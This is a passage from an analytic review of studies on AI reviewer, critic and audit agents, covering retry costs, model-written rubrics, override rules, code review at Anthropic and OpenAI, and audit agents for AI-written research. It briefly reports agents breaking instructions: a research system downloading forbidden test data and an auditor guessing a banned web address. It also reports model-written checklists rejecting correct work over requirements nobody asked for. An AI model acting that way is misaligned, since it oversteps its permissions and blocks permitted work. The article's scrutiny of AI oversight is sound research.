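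The 38.6% is the share of customer credits spent on second and later attempts in the 392 sessions with retries (7,842 of 20,326 credits). Retries added 63% to the cost of the first attempts in those sessions. The overhead would be lower if it included the 130 sessions without retries, and higher if it counted the critics' reviews of first attempts, which the figure seems to leave out. The 109 sessions that needed six or more extra attempts used 68% of the retry credits.

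Measuring the true overhead of the critics in Isotopes would require running the same requests without them. The paper's only comparison of this kind uses one invoice task with a known discrepancy of $40. A single agent found the right discrepancy in 6 of 10 trials, and the full system in 18 of 20. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.14 by Fisher's exact test). The full system took 4.2 minutes on average, while the single agent took one to two, so the single agent could have made at least two attempts in the same time.

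The paper also reports that asking the single agent to verify its answer reduced accuracy, because the agent abandoned the right answer in three of five trials. But the researchers tried this only when the first answer was right, so verification could not have corrected an error.

The study is a company's account of its own product. It can establish that the design works in commercial use, how often critics send work back and what the retries cost, because the company records these things directly. It doesn't show how many errors the critics caught or whether their independence caused the improvement. A rejection brings a critique, another attempt and sometimes a stronger writer, and the study doesn't separate these effects or test a system without critics on the same budget. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues themselves describe their baselines as illustrative.

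### Criteria that demand too much

In a March 2026 engineering post, Anthropic describes a coding system that, like Isotopes, sets criteria before the work starts. The worker and an evaluator negotiate a "sprint contract" before each stage. One contract for a program that makes video games had 27 criteria for the level editor alone. Early versions of the evaluator found real problems but dismissed them as minor and approved the work, so the developer revised the evaluator's prompt several times. In one comparison, the full system cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent, but it produced a playable game, while the single agent's game did not respond to input. With a newer model, the evaluator became unnecessary on tasks that the worker could do reliably alone.

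Criteria written by a model can also make a reviewer far too strict. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had models grade security reports with checklists, and a report had to meet every item to pass. The models passed about 96% of correct reports when using hand-written checklists, but only about 4% when using checklists written by Claude Opus 5.5. They rejected every flawed report with both kinds. Changing the grading model changed these rates by only a few percentage points. Correct reports failed the generated checklists mostly because the checklists included requirements that were not in the task, such as advice on fixing a problem.

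Requiring a report to pass every checklist item increases false rejections, because they add up across items as they do across a panel of critics. For one set of generated checklists, allowing one failed item raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%.

In the Isotopes system, a planner writes the criteria and every critic must approve the work, so this system could also reject good work. The user's approval of the criteria gives some protection, but a check that wrongly fails 5% of good work may look reasonable to someone reading it. Trying the criteria on work already known to be correct would be a better test.

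### Broad and evidence-gated override

A veto sends an answer back to the worker that wrote it, while an override replaces it with the reviewer's own answer. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (Ali, 2026) compares two policies for when to allow an override. Under broad override, any reviewer recommendation that the system can read becomes the final decision. Under an evidence gate, the recommendation takes effect only if the reviewer correctly shows that the worker's choice breaks a binding rule and that the replacement obeys it. A program checks this evidence against the task's data.

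In the first set of tasks, an agent considered seven policies and had to choose the one that best suited everyone from those acceptable to one protected party. The second set used the same structure for portfolios of public projects, with limits on cost and coverage. Ali gave the reviewers, two small open models (Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B), three kinds of proposal: the correct choice, one that broke the binding constraint, and one that met it but was not the best. Ali applied both authority rules to the same reviews, so any difference in outcome came only from the reviewer's authority.

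The table shows how many percentage points the evidence gate added to the share of correct final choices, compared with broad override.

| Tasks | Reviewer | Correct proposals | Rule-breaking proposals | Allowed but not best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies | Qwen | +88.5 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Policies | Mistral | +88.5 | 0.0 | −6.3 |
| Portfolios | Qwen | +59.4 | −2.1 | −51.0 |
| Portfolios | Mistral | +40.6 | 0.0 | −87.5 |

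Because the gate blocks every change to an allowed proposal, it was bound to help when the proposal was correct and hurt when it could be improved. The experiment measures the size of these effects. On the policy tasks, each reviewer with broad override replaced 85 of 96 correct choices with worse ones. On the portfolio tasks, Mistral spoiled fewer correct choices than Qwen and improved more of the others, so restricting Mistral did more harm.

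Which rule is better therefore depends on how often the worker is already right. When no proposal breaks the binding rule, the gate gives more correct choices if

share of proposals already correct > loss ÷ (gain + loss)

Here the gain is the gate's effect on correct proposals, and the loss is the size of its effect on proposals that are allowed but not the best. For portfolios, the threshold is 46% with Qwen and 68% with Mistral. For policies, it is only 2.3% with Qwen and 6.6% with Mistral.

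### Why the two models responded differently

The original review form always called for a recommendation, which may have encouraged needless changes. So Ali repeated the policy test on 48 tasks with a form that let the reviewer retain the proposal, replace it or escalate the decision. The table shows the results when the system carried out every replacement.

| Result, out of 48 | Qwen | Mistral |
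|---|---|---|
| Correct proposal kept | 48 | 0 |
| Rule-breaking proposal brought into compliance | 27 | 47 |
| Allowed proposal improved to the best choice | 0 | 30 |
| Allowed proposal changed to one that breaks the rule | 0 | 5 |

Qwen kept nearly every proposal, including 19 that broke the rule, so the evidence gate had no harmful changes to block. Mistral replaced nearly every proposal, and there the gate preserved all 48 correct ones and prevented five new violations, but it also blocked 30 improvements. Neither model escalated. Ali could not determine why the two models responded so differently to the same form, but suggests that the wording of the options, their place in the form and each model's training may all have contributed.

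The gate can also leave a reviewer changing few results. When each model reviewed policy proposals generated by the same model instead of supplied ones, Qwen with broad override corrected two wrong choices and made seven right ones wrong, while Mistral corrected six and made four wrong. With the gate, Qwen corrected one and made none wrong, and Mistral corrected none and made none wrong.

In these tasks, the program that checked the evidence could have found the violations without a reviewer. An evidence gate is more useful when a fault is hard to find but easy to confirm, such as the log line that broke a worker's search pattern in Zhang and colleagues' coding experiment. A blank invoice number is also easy to confirm, but a critic's claim that a chart misrepresents a trend is not.

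### Evidence strong enough to overturn an answer

Running a program can supply evidence even when there is no explicit rule to check. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took a majority vote over 16 answers to each of 150 competition math questions. They replaced the winning answer only when enough of eight further attempts agreed on a different one. When the model wrote programs and at least five of the eight results agreed, the override corrected 2.81 answers per 100 and made 0.67 correct answers wrong. Requiring six to agree corrected 2.59 and made none wrong. The study does not establish that running the programs caused the improvement, since writing a program may also lead a model to approach the problem differently.

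Further reasoning by the same model rarely changed the vote. Reasoning by a more accurate model corrected some of a weaker model's answers, but the combination showed no clear advantage over using the more accurate model alone.

A reviewer can do more harm when it can overturn an answer on its own. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures*, had models plan disaster-response work with 26 software tools and selected the most common plan for each task. They then let a verifier that had the tools' specifications overturn these selections. It fixed 90 wrong selections but overturned 175 correct ones.

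As a compromise, Ali proposes that the reviewer's decision be binding when a program can confirm a violation. Any other recommended change would go to a vote, a person or a more expensive review. Ali did not test this arrangement.

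## Review agents in software companies

Most experiments described so far scored the reviewer against an answer key or a list of planted errors. Companies that run review agents on real code have neither, so they judge the agents largely by what happens to the code afterward.

Code changes at software companies usually arrive as pull requests. A programmer or an agent proposes a change, reviewers read the diff (the lines added and removed), and the team merges the change into the main copy of the code. If the change causes trouble later, the team can revert it, which means undoing the merge.

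### How the Claude Code team reviews a change

Claude writes about 90% of the code for Anthropic's Claude Code. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, an October post on Anthropic's developer blog, describes the checks that a typical change goes through:

1. Before anyone opens a pull request, Claude runs the tests, the build and a linter, a program that looks for suspicious code. A second agent then reviews the diff in a fresh session.
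2. On the pull request itself, automatic checks run the tests on several platforms and build the program. A failure blocks the merge.
3. Several agents search for bugs in parallel. Other agents, the verifiers, vote on each finding, and the system ranks the surviving findings by severity.
4. A separate review looks for security problems. An open finding from either review blocks the merge.
5. A classifier estimates the risk of the change and requires approval from two people, one person or nobody. Some parts of the code always need a person.
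6. A merge queue applies the change to the latest version of the main code and repeats the checks.
7. The change goes out behind a flag, a switch that can turn it off quickly. Anthropic's employees use it first, and the public gets it gradually.

The vote in the third step can only remove findings. It should reduce false alarms, but it may also discard some real bugs, and it can't recover a bug that every searching agent missed.

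The process also needs a stopping rule. The blog post *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that one of the team's pull requests went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions another problem, a reviewer that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change.

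Anthropic gives its internal review agents more authority than it first gave the ones it sells. According to Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation, the customer product's findings neither approve nor block a pull request. In November 2026, the company launched a beta version of Claude Ship, which *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) describes as a set of agents that review pull requests. Claude Ship can also fix problems and apply a team's own approval policy.

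### More merges and a smaller share of reverts

From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests in Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. These figures don't show that the review agents caused either change.

A change in the mix of pull requests could produce the same figures. Suppose a team merges 1,000 pull requests in June and reverts 50 of them, or 5%. In September it merges 1,000 similar pull requests and again reverts 50, but it also merges 1,000 small, safe changes and reverts only 10. Merges have doubled and the share reverted has fallen by 40%, to 3%, although review is no better and the number of reverts has risen to 60.

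The worker agent could also have improved. A coding model that is more capable, or that tests its work more thoroughly before opening a pull request, submits fewer bad changes with or without review. To show that the review agents caused the improvement, the team would have to send a random sample of changes through the same process without them and compare the results.

Similar comparisons elsewhere suggest the opposite. Osmani's essay *Agentic Code Review* (2026), published four months before he co-wrote the Anthropic post, cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers. As their teams moved from low to high use of AI, incidents per pull request more than tripled, and merges without any review rose by 31.3%. Faros sells products in this market, as Osmani notes, and its comparison cannot isolate the effect of review either.

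Anthropic's stated goal is for most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author, and with no increase in reverts or incidents. The team therefore tracks how many people approve each change, how many comments they write and how long a change waits for them. By that standard, spending less time on human review would count as success even if the team caught no more bugs and the revert rate stayed flat.

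### The same model in every role

The main criticism of this process is that Claude fills every reviewing role. As paddo points out, it searches for bugs, votes and reviews security, and in most cases it is also the worker. A blind spot in Claude could therefore affect every vote.

paddo supported the criticism with his own records. He has Claude review his changes, then has Codex, Grok or Gemini review them again, and then has Claude check the second reviewer's findings. Between September 20 and October 27, he ran 51 second reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 45 of them, the other model found at least one bug that Claude then accepted as real, and in 29 it found a serious one. In one case, Codex and Grok both found a bug that counted a refund twice after a payment service timed out.

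The records are weaker evidence than they look, partly because the 44 serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 reviews with a serious finding. Some bugs may also have entered the code between the two reviews. More importantly, paddo did not have Claude review the same changes a second time. In Song's experiment, two fresh Claude reviews shared only about half of their findings, so a second Claude review might have caught some of these bugs too.

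paddo's tests of models as workers give better evidence of a repeatable blind spot. On one change, Claude Opus failed the same two tests in all four runs, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another change, no model from any company passed. These tests measure how models write code, so they don't show that Claude would have missed the same faults in a review.

A later Anthropic post, *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026), partly addresses the criticism, though not as a direct reply. It recommends relying on tests as evidence. In a property test, the developer or agent states a rule that should always hold, such as that an account balance cannot be negative, and a conventional program generates thousands of inputs that try to break it. These inputs do not depend on the model's assumptions about which cases matter. However, if a model chooses the rule,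 the test can still reflect any misunderstanding it has of the task.

Osmani also reports that a separate grader raised success by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop in internal tests on generating structured files. The gain could come from the grading criteria or the extra computation as well as from the grader being separate.

### OpenAI's evidence on shared blind spots

OpenAI also uses one underlying model, Codex, to write and review code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote alone. Code changes followed 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on pull requests by people.

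Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains about as effective on Codex's code. But both percentages depend on what the reviewer noticed. If Codex writes a bug and then overlooks it in review, it leaves no comment, and neither percentage changes.

The second test is more informative because it starts from known bugs. It used problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed, and measured what share of them the newer reviewer found with different amounts of computation. The newer reviewer consistently found a larger share in human-written code than in Codex's code, and its detection rate on Codex's code fell more steeply as computation was reduced.

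Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in how hard the bugs are to find, for example if Codex had already fixed its easy mistakes and left only subtle ones. The test also leaves out bugs that the earlier reviewer missed, which would include any in a persistent blind spot.

### Why OpenAI prefers precision to recall

Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted a lower detection rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They consider a comment worthwhile when this quantity is positive:

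P(correct) × benefit − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Rearranging the formula gives the lowest probability of being right at which the reviewer should comment:

P(correct) > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (benefit + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a developer needs 10 minutes to check a comment and loses another 5 if it is wrong. For a bug that would take up an hour later, the reviewer should comment only if the chance that it is right exceeds 15 ÷ 65, or 23%. For a typing error that would take up only 5 minutes, the threshold is 15 ÷ 10, or 150%, so the reviewer should not comment even when it is certain. Trębacz and colleagues likewise warn that a correct comment about style can do more harm than good.

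The right balance between catching mistakes and avoiding false alarms depends on who uses the review. While training a model to write code, OpenAI uses automatic checks that aim to catch as many mistakes as possible, because no developer has to read the false alarms. If an agent rather than a person checks the comments, checking takes less effort, so the threshold for making a comment falls. But the agent may then make needless changes to correct code.

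Giving a reviewer better information can improve both precision and recall. When OpenAI first gave GPT-5 only the diff, the model found many important problems but raised many false alarms. When it could also see the whole codebase and run code, it caught more critical problems with fewer false alarms, and training for code review improved it further. This fits the controlled results for coding agents, where the critic that could run the program did well.

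A reviewer that favors precision is designed not to report some of the bugs it suspects, so a review with no comments is weaker evidence that the code is correct. Trębacz and colleagues call overreliance a serious risk, since a team may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

### Reviewers that have to disagree

Anthropic's verifiers vote on findings. In *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), a second agent argues with the reviewer instead. All the agents in the tests were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the design relies on separate roles and contexts rather than different models.

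The worker writes a version of the code, which stays fixed while a reviewer and a critic discuss it. The reviewer writes a review, the critic challenges it, and the reviewer responds. They continue until they agree or reach five rounds. If they agree immediately that the code has no flaws, the system accepts it. Otherwise, the worker edits the code using the agreed review, and the process starts again.

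Qiu and Gill compared this method with simpler designs and with MARS, in which three reviewers work separately and a fourth agent combines their reviews. LiveCodeBench tests whether programs solve contest problems. SWE-PRBench compares an agent's comments on 100 real pull requests with those of human reviewers.

| Method | Agents | LiveCodeBench | SWE-PRBench, F1 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
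| No review | 1 | 77% | – | 71.6% |
| Self-review | 1 | 77% | – | – |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 0.495 | – |
| Two reviewers | 3 | 75% | 0.503 | – |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 0.501 | 72.6% |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 0.457 | 75.2% |
| Adversarial Review, evidence rule | 3 | – | 0.533 | – |

On LiveCodeBench, adding one or two ordinary reviewers did not help, while Adversarial Review solved about ten more of the 105 problems than the unreviewed worker. On SWE-PRBench, however, the original version of Adversarial Review had the lowest score. Qiu and Gill traced this to what they call false consensus, in which the agents agree without enough evidence.

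In one case, the reviewer approved a change and the critic pointed out a real bug. The reviewer rejected the objection without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the final review left out the bug. In another, the critic accepted the reviewer's doubtful findings and added a speculative one of its own. The two agents ended up agreeing in both cases, but their agreement was weak evidence that the review was correct.

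Under the evidence rule, the critic can agree with a finding, disagree by citing code that contradicts it, or raise a concern that it cannot prove. When the critic raises a concern, the reviewer must cite code that confirms the bug or drop the finding. This change to the prompts raised F1 from 0.457 to 0.533.

Qiu and Gill designed the rule after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the improvement may be smaller on new pull requests. The score also uses human reviewers' comments as the answer key, so a real bug they missed can count as a false alarm.

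On SWE-bench Verified, the method solved 3.6 percentage points more of the issues than Claude Code without review, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. Chance can change a single run's score on this benchmark by 3.6 points. Qiu and Gill did not test giving the worker four separate attempts, which could have used the same number of tokens.

Two of the issues show how the discussion can help or hurt. In the plotting library Matplotlib, the critic noticed that the reviewer had looked in the wrong place, and the worker fixed the function that caused the bug instead of the symptom. In the astronomy library Astropy, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called a certain function on its own. The critic did not object that this was outside the task. The worker added code for it, and the patch failed the tests. The unreviewed worker had solved the issue with a smaller patch.

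### How common self-review is

In a survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering leaders, 47% of respondents said their organizations rely on AI coding agents to review code that those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). The survey drew 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, of whom 325 finished it.

That wording covers very different arrangements, including an agent that rereads its work in the same conversation and possibly a fresh session of the same product. Khullar and colleagues found that models judged their own patches much more accurately in a new conversation. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and benefits if companies worry about agents checking themselves.

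Most of these organizations probably have a person review code as well as an agent. In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 29% of respondents must have reported both kinds of review. The manual reviews may not be thorough, since 58% said they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail.

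### What the field measures count

Companies that sell review agents often report the share of comments that developers act on. Developers act on 52.7% of comments from OpenAI's reviewer. In *State of AI Code Review 2026* (2026), a report by the vendor Kodus, developers implemented 33% of 180,739 suggestions. The monthly rate rose from 25% to 48% in eight months, and the latest figures may be too low because developers have had less time to act on recent suggestions.

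The measure favors a reviewer that makes few comments. A reviewer that makes 10 comments and gets 9 accepted scores 90%, while one that makes 100 and gets 50 accepted scores 50% but leads to 41 more changes. Neither score counts the bugs the reviewer missed.

An accepted comment is also becoming weaker evidence that a person found it useful. *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (Osmani, 2026) reports that on the Claude Code team, an agent has often fixed the problems a reviewer raised by the time the author returns to the pull request. The acceptance rate then partly measures how readily one agent acts on another's criticism, right or wrong. Rules that block a merge until someone deals with each finding can also raise the rate.

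An advantage of counting reverts is that someone judged each of those changes bad enough to undo. But the count misses faults that a team fixes with another pull request or by turning the feature off with a flag, so better flags can lower the revert rate even when just as many bugs reach users. The latest month also looks better than it is because recent changes have had less time to cause trouble.

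The number of escaped bugs, those found after release, is the closest measure of what a reviewer should prevent, but it also depends on how hard people look and how many users the product has. Some teams divide this number by all the bugs they found, before and after release. The resulting escape rate can fall without fewer bugs reaching users. For example, if 20 bugs escape and reviewers catch 80, the rate is 20%, but if the reviewers also report another 100 trivial bugs, it falls to 10%.

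Few companies collect even this imperfect evidence. In the LeadDev survey, 22% of respondents said their organizations track escaped defects, 30% said they track AI token use, and 24% said they track no measures of code review.

Bugs that earlier checks missed can also become test cases for the reviewer. According to paddo, Anthropic turns every past incident into a test case and drops any change to the reviewer's model, prompts or tools that does not raise its score on these tests. The test set also needs code changes that turned out to be sound, so that the team can measure how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

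## Audit agents for research written by AI

An error in a research report can survive much longer than a bad code change, which may fail a test or cause trouble that makes a team undo it. No test suite decides whether a research conclusion is right, and checking one claim may mean searching thousands of lines of code and logs. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for computational research that includes reviewer agents, called audit agents, to do this kind of search.

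In the main test, an audit agent with the full research record found nearly all the claims that the experimenters had altered in a report. It is harder to measure how well audit agents find mistakes in the research itself, and the only evidence is a few examples.

### What the audit agents can see

DiscoveryAgent works in rounds, and each round normally tests one hypothesis. A director agent sends requests, called queries, to other agents that write code, analyze data or search the literature. Between rounds, a scientist can choose, edit or replace the next hypothesis, or leave the choice to the system.

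After every query, the system saves a checkpoint with the director's conversation, the intermediate results, the report so far and the settings. It also keeps every version of the code, data and figures, labeled by round and query. An auditor can therefore trace a sentence in the final report to the query behind it and open the code as it stood at that point.

The audit agents take no part in the research. A read-only version can search and read the whole record but can't change it or fetch web pages. Another version can also run code, so it can repeat an analysis or try a new one. It saves its work in a separate folder, which keeps the original research intact. Neither version has a veto. Scientists ask the audit agents questions and decide what to do with the answers.

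### Fifty claims, half of them altered

The automated benchmark used research on classifying variable stars produced by three systems: DiscoveryAgent, an autonomous research system called Kosmos, and an ordinary coding agent repeatedly prompted to continue. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from each system's final report and altered 25 of them, repeating this five times with different selections. The alterations changed numbers, exaggerated effects, removed caveats, or described validation steps that never took place.

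The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, worked in a fresh session with the claims and the research record. It labeled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain, and only a "misrepresented" label counted as a detection. Claude models had carried out DiscoveryAgent's research and altered the claims, so this was cross-model review.

With DiscoveryAgent's record, the auditor reached an F1 of 0.965, or just under two mistakes per 50 claims, counting both missed alterations and false alarms. The same auditor's F1 was 0.268 when it had only the altered report.

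The auditor's lower score, an F1 of 0.268, reflects how few claims it flagged, which is reasonable for a reviewer without evidence. If its flags were at least as accurate as random ones, it caught only 15% to 18% of the altered claims. Half the claims were false, so an auditor that flagged everything would have scored 0.67, and the lower score does not mean that this one did worse than guessing in the usual sense.

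The auditor also did worse with the records of the other two systems, where the evidence was harder to find. One alteration changed a coverage figure in the Kosmos report from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six audits caught it, because the relevant summary pointed to another file for the true value. The coding agent's report originally warned that the agent had chosen and evaluated its model on the same data. All three audits missed the removal of this warning. The evidence was in the record but scattered across separate experiments.

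The three sets of alterations differed in difficulty, but DiscoveryAgent's record still gave the highest detection rate after adjusting for this. A larger uncertainty is that each system supplied only one report, on one dataset. Altering different claims in the same report does not show how much the score would vary between research projects.

### Eight researchers and 36 planted errors

Queen and colleagues also tested whether an audit agent helps human reviewers. They generated a paper from an unfinished DiscoveryAgent project on predicting the effects of protein mutations, then planted 36 errors in it. Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to review the paper. Four of them, chosen at random, got the paper and the code but could not use AI tools. The other four also got the checkpoints and a read-only audit agent.

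| Result | Paper and code | With checkpoints and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Findings per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Detection rate per person | 0.7% | 9.7% |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 (5%) | 14 of 33 (42%) |

The paper's abstract reports that scientists with audit agents found 14 times as many valid errors. They found an average of 3.50 each, against 0.25 in the comparison group, where one person found a single error and the others found none. If that group had found one more error, the ratio would have been 7. Scientists with an audit agent still missed about 90% of the planted errors on average, and all four together found at most 14 of the 36.

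With four people in each group, a standard rank test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.029, even if everyone in one group beats everyone in the other. The difference is large enough that an audit agent probably helped, but the study, which Queen and colleagues call preliminary, does not establish by how much.

Some of the 19 unmatched findings from the group with audit agents may be real faults in the AI-written paper rather than false alarms. The participants could also filter out an auditor's mistakes. One participant pointed to a figure to challenge a numerical error that the audit agent had reported, and the agent withdrew the finding.

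One group had both an AI assistant and the checkpoints while the other had neither, so the comparison can't separate their effects. A third group with an ordinary coding agent, the paper and the code would show whether the special record helps people or whether any capable AI assistant would work as well.

### Planted errors and natural ones

The planted errors in these tests differed from a worker's own mistakes because the experimenters altered the report after the research was complete, so the record still contained the truth. The auditor only had to notice that the report did not match the record.

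A paper's claims can match its code even when the research is wrong. In a DiscoveryAgent project on immune cells, the system classified genes as related copies because their names began with the same letters, such as CD. A claim based on that grouping would match the code. An auditor needs background knowledge that gene names are a poor guide to ancestry to object to it.

An audit did expose this mistake, and audit agents found other natural errors. In the protein project, one traced predictions to test data that the system had downloaded against instructions. The researchers restored an earlier checkpoint, blocked the source and reran the later rounds. In the immune-cell project, audit agents repeated an analysis that linked a class of genes to drug targets. Most of the link disappeared once they accounted for how well documented each gene was. These cases show that audit agents can find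 serious problems in real research, but they don't provide a detection rate because nobody knows how many problems the agents missed.

False alarms also make up a larger share of an auditor's flags when errors are rare. On the benchmark, where half the claims were false, an auditor that catches 96.5% of false claims and wrongly flags 3.5% of true ones would have an F1 of 0.965. 96.5% of its flags would be correct, but that share would fall to 36% if only one claim in 50 were false.

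The choice of planted errors also affects the score. For the human study, the researchers removed errors that were easy to find or seemed almost impossible to find in an hour. Natural errors include both kinds, so the 9.7% detection rate does not apply to them.

### Reviewers that see only the manuscript

In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) planted 145 errors in 55 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed the manuscripts without code or data. Each error contradicted something else in the manuscript, so a careful reader could in principle detect it.

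With an ordinary review prompt, the models detected 12.1% of the errors on average. Adding an instruction to check the numbers in the abstract against the results, and descriptions of figures against the figures themselves, raised this to 22.2% without an extra model call. The improvement was very unlikely to be due to chance. However, Alharbi reports no false-alarm rate, so the more demanding prompt may also have produced more unfounded objections.

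Detection depended heavily on the type of error. Given only the text and the ordinary prompt, Pixtral-Large caught 67% of invalid statistical claims, such as calling a result significant at p = 0.08, and Qwen caught 28%. For numbers that contradicted each other, Pixtral-Large caught 36% and Qwen caught 1%. Neither model caught any claim that reversed the direction of a trend.

Giving the models the figures as well as the text made them detect fewer errors and award higher scores. When they had only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had not received.

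### An auditor with little left to fix

*When Do Agents Help?* (Metzger, 2026) tested a reviewer on errors the worker had made itself. The worker, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, matched segments of classical texts in four languages with the corresponding passages of an English translation. A different model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, then reviewed the result in a fresh session and could request revisions. Human editors had already matched the texts, so Metzger could count how many of their 9,833 matches each system recovered.

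On 452 fairly short texts, the worker recovered 93.9% of the matches, and the auditor added 0.03 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.24). The auditor approved 97% of the texts on first review. The revisions it requested gained 16 matches and lost 13, while the cost at list prices rose from $2.03 to $6.02.

The auditor had little to improve. A panel of three other models judged most of the remaining disagreements with the editors to be defensible choices. By the panel's majority verdicts, the worker had made 68 errors in the whole collection, and 59 remained after the audit.

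The results were very different for ten complete Pāli discourses of up to about 6,600 words, which included the translator's notes. A single call to the worker model recovered 71.5% of the matches. Running the worker as an agent recovered 84.3%, and the audit raised this to 92.1%, gaining 116 matches and losing none.

All of that gain came from the three longest discourses, where one error could make many matches wrong. In one of them, the worker had shifted 63 consecutive segments by one position. Such an error is easy to confirm by reading the two texts side by side, and correcting it fixes dozens of matches at once. The 116 matches are therefore much weaker evidence than 116 separate repairs would be.

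Dividing the long texts into pieces of about 850 words removed the auditor's advantage. A single call per piece recovered 93.4%, compared with 93.6% for the audited agent. Metzger used the editors' matches to locate the pieces, so a real user could not copy this method exactly. Still, the result suggests that shorter tasks could prevent many of the errors an auditor would otherwise have to find.

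An auditor with tools can also break rules. In one session, the auditor tried to guess the address of a web page where the two texts would already be matched, although its instructions forbade this. The page did not exist.

### Why the results differ

| Test | Evidence available to the reviewer | Errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoveryAgent benchmark | Full research record | Altered claims in a list | F1 of 0.965 |
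| The same benchmark without the record | Report only | The same claims | F1 of 0.268 |
| DiscoveryAgent human study | Paper, code, checkpoints and audit agent | Planted anywhere in a paper | 9.7% detected per person |
| Alharbi | Manuscript only | Planted anywhere in a paper | 12.1% to 22.2% detected |
| Metzger, short texts | Both complete texts | The worker's own, and few | No clear gain |
| Metzger, long texts | Both complete texts | The worker's own, often large | 7.8 points gained |

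Access to the underlying evidence is the best-supported explanation, because the first two rows differ only in whether the auditor had the research record. But it cannot by itself explain Alharbi's low detection rates, since the contradictions were in the manuscripts. The two models in that study are much weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol. They also had to choose which of a manuscript's many statements to check, which is harder than giving a verdict on each claim in a list, as the DiscoveryAgent auditor did.

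Model strength seems to matter more when evidence is hard to find. Two weaker versions of GPT-5.6 did almost as well as Sol with DiscoveryAgent's organized record, but fell further behind with the other systems' records. A team that can't afford the strongest auditor may therefore gain a lot from keeping better records.

None of these studies isolates the effect of the reviewer's independence. The successful auditors, like the critics that ran a coding agent's program, may have succeeded more because of what they could check than because they were separate from the worker.

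### Judgments with no planted answer

Some research decisions can't be checked against a record, such as which of two proposed projects is more worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models predict experienced researchers' choices between AI safety research proposals. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

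Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident in both scores after discussion and the scores differed by at least two points. To estimate human performance, they compared that researcher's ranking of each pair with scores from researchers who had not taken part in that discussion.

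The benchmark's answers record which proposals researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked better. Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement reached 68% for judgments made with strong confidence after discussion, and the minimum score gap helped raise it further.

In the online exchange about *TASTE*, a reader objected that the comparison with humans was unfair because the models had no discussion stage. The reply accepted that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion.

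Fable 5's score of 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. On 92 pairs, a model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of trials. The study tested 19 models, and if all of them had guessed independently, there would have been roughly a 40% to 50% chance that the best one reached about 60%. However, Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% as it used more computation for reasoning, which is some evidence of skill.

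Part of Fable 5's difficulty may come from a tendency to focus on how well a proposal answers its research question. The researchers' instructions told the models not to do this, but they often did, even with the instructions in view. Fable 5 matched the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that it matched them on only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs, where both proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on the same-question pairs rose by 17 points.

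Models have done better on tasks where experiments can show whose judgment was right. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), a model designed a series of experiments, another agent ran them, and the score depended on the results. The best human expert on each task needed 2.3 times as much computation for experiments as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). However, that model was not included in the TASTE study, and it could learn from each result before choosing the next experiment. A reviewer that has to judge a proposal before anyone has tried it doesn't get that feedback.

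## Reviewers compared with extra compute at equal budgets

In most of the studies described so far, the system with a reviewer used more computation than the unreviewed worker it outperformed. Few researchers have compared reviewers with other methods using equal amounts of computation, and most of the evidence from such comparisons concerns debate among agents.

### How PACE divides a gain

*PACE* (Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation; Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proposes rules for comparing a multi-agent system with a single agent. Under these rules, researchers record six kinds of resource for both systems and compare each kind separately. The table shows how the six apply to review.

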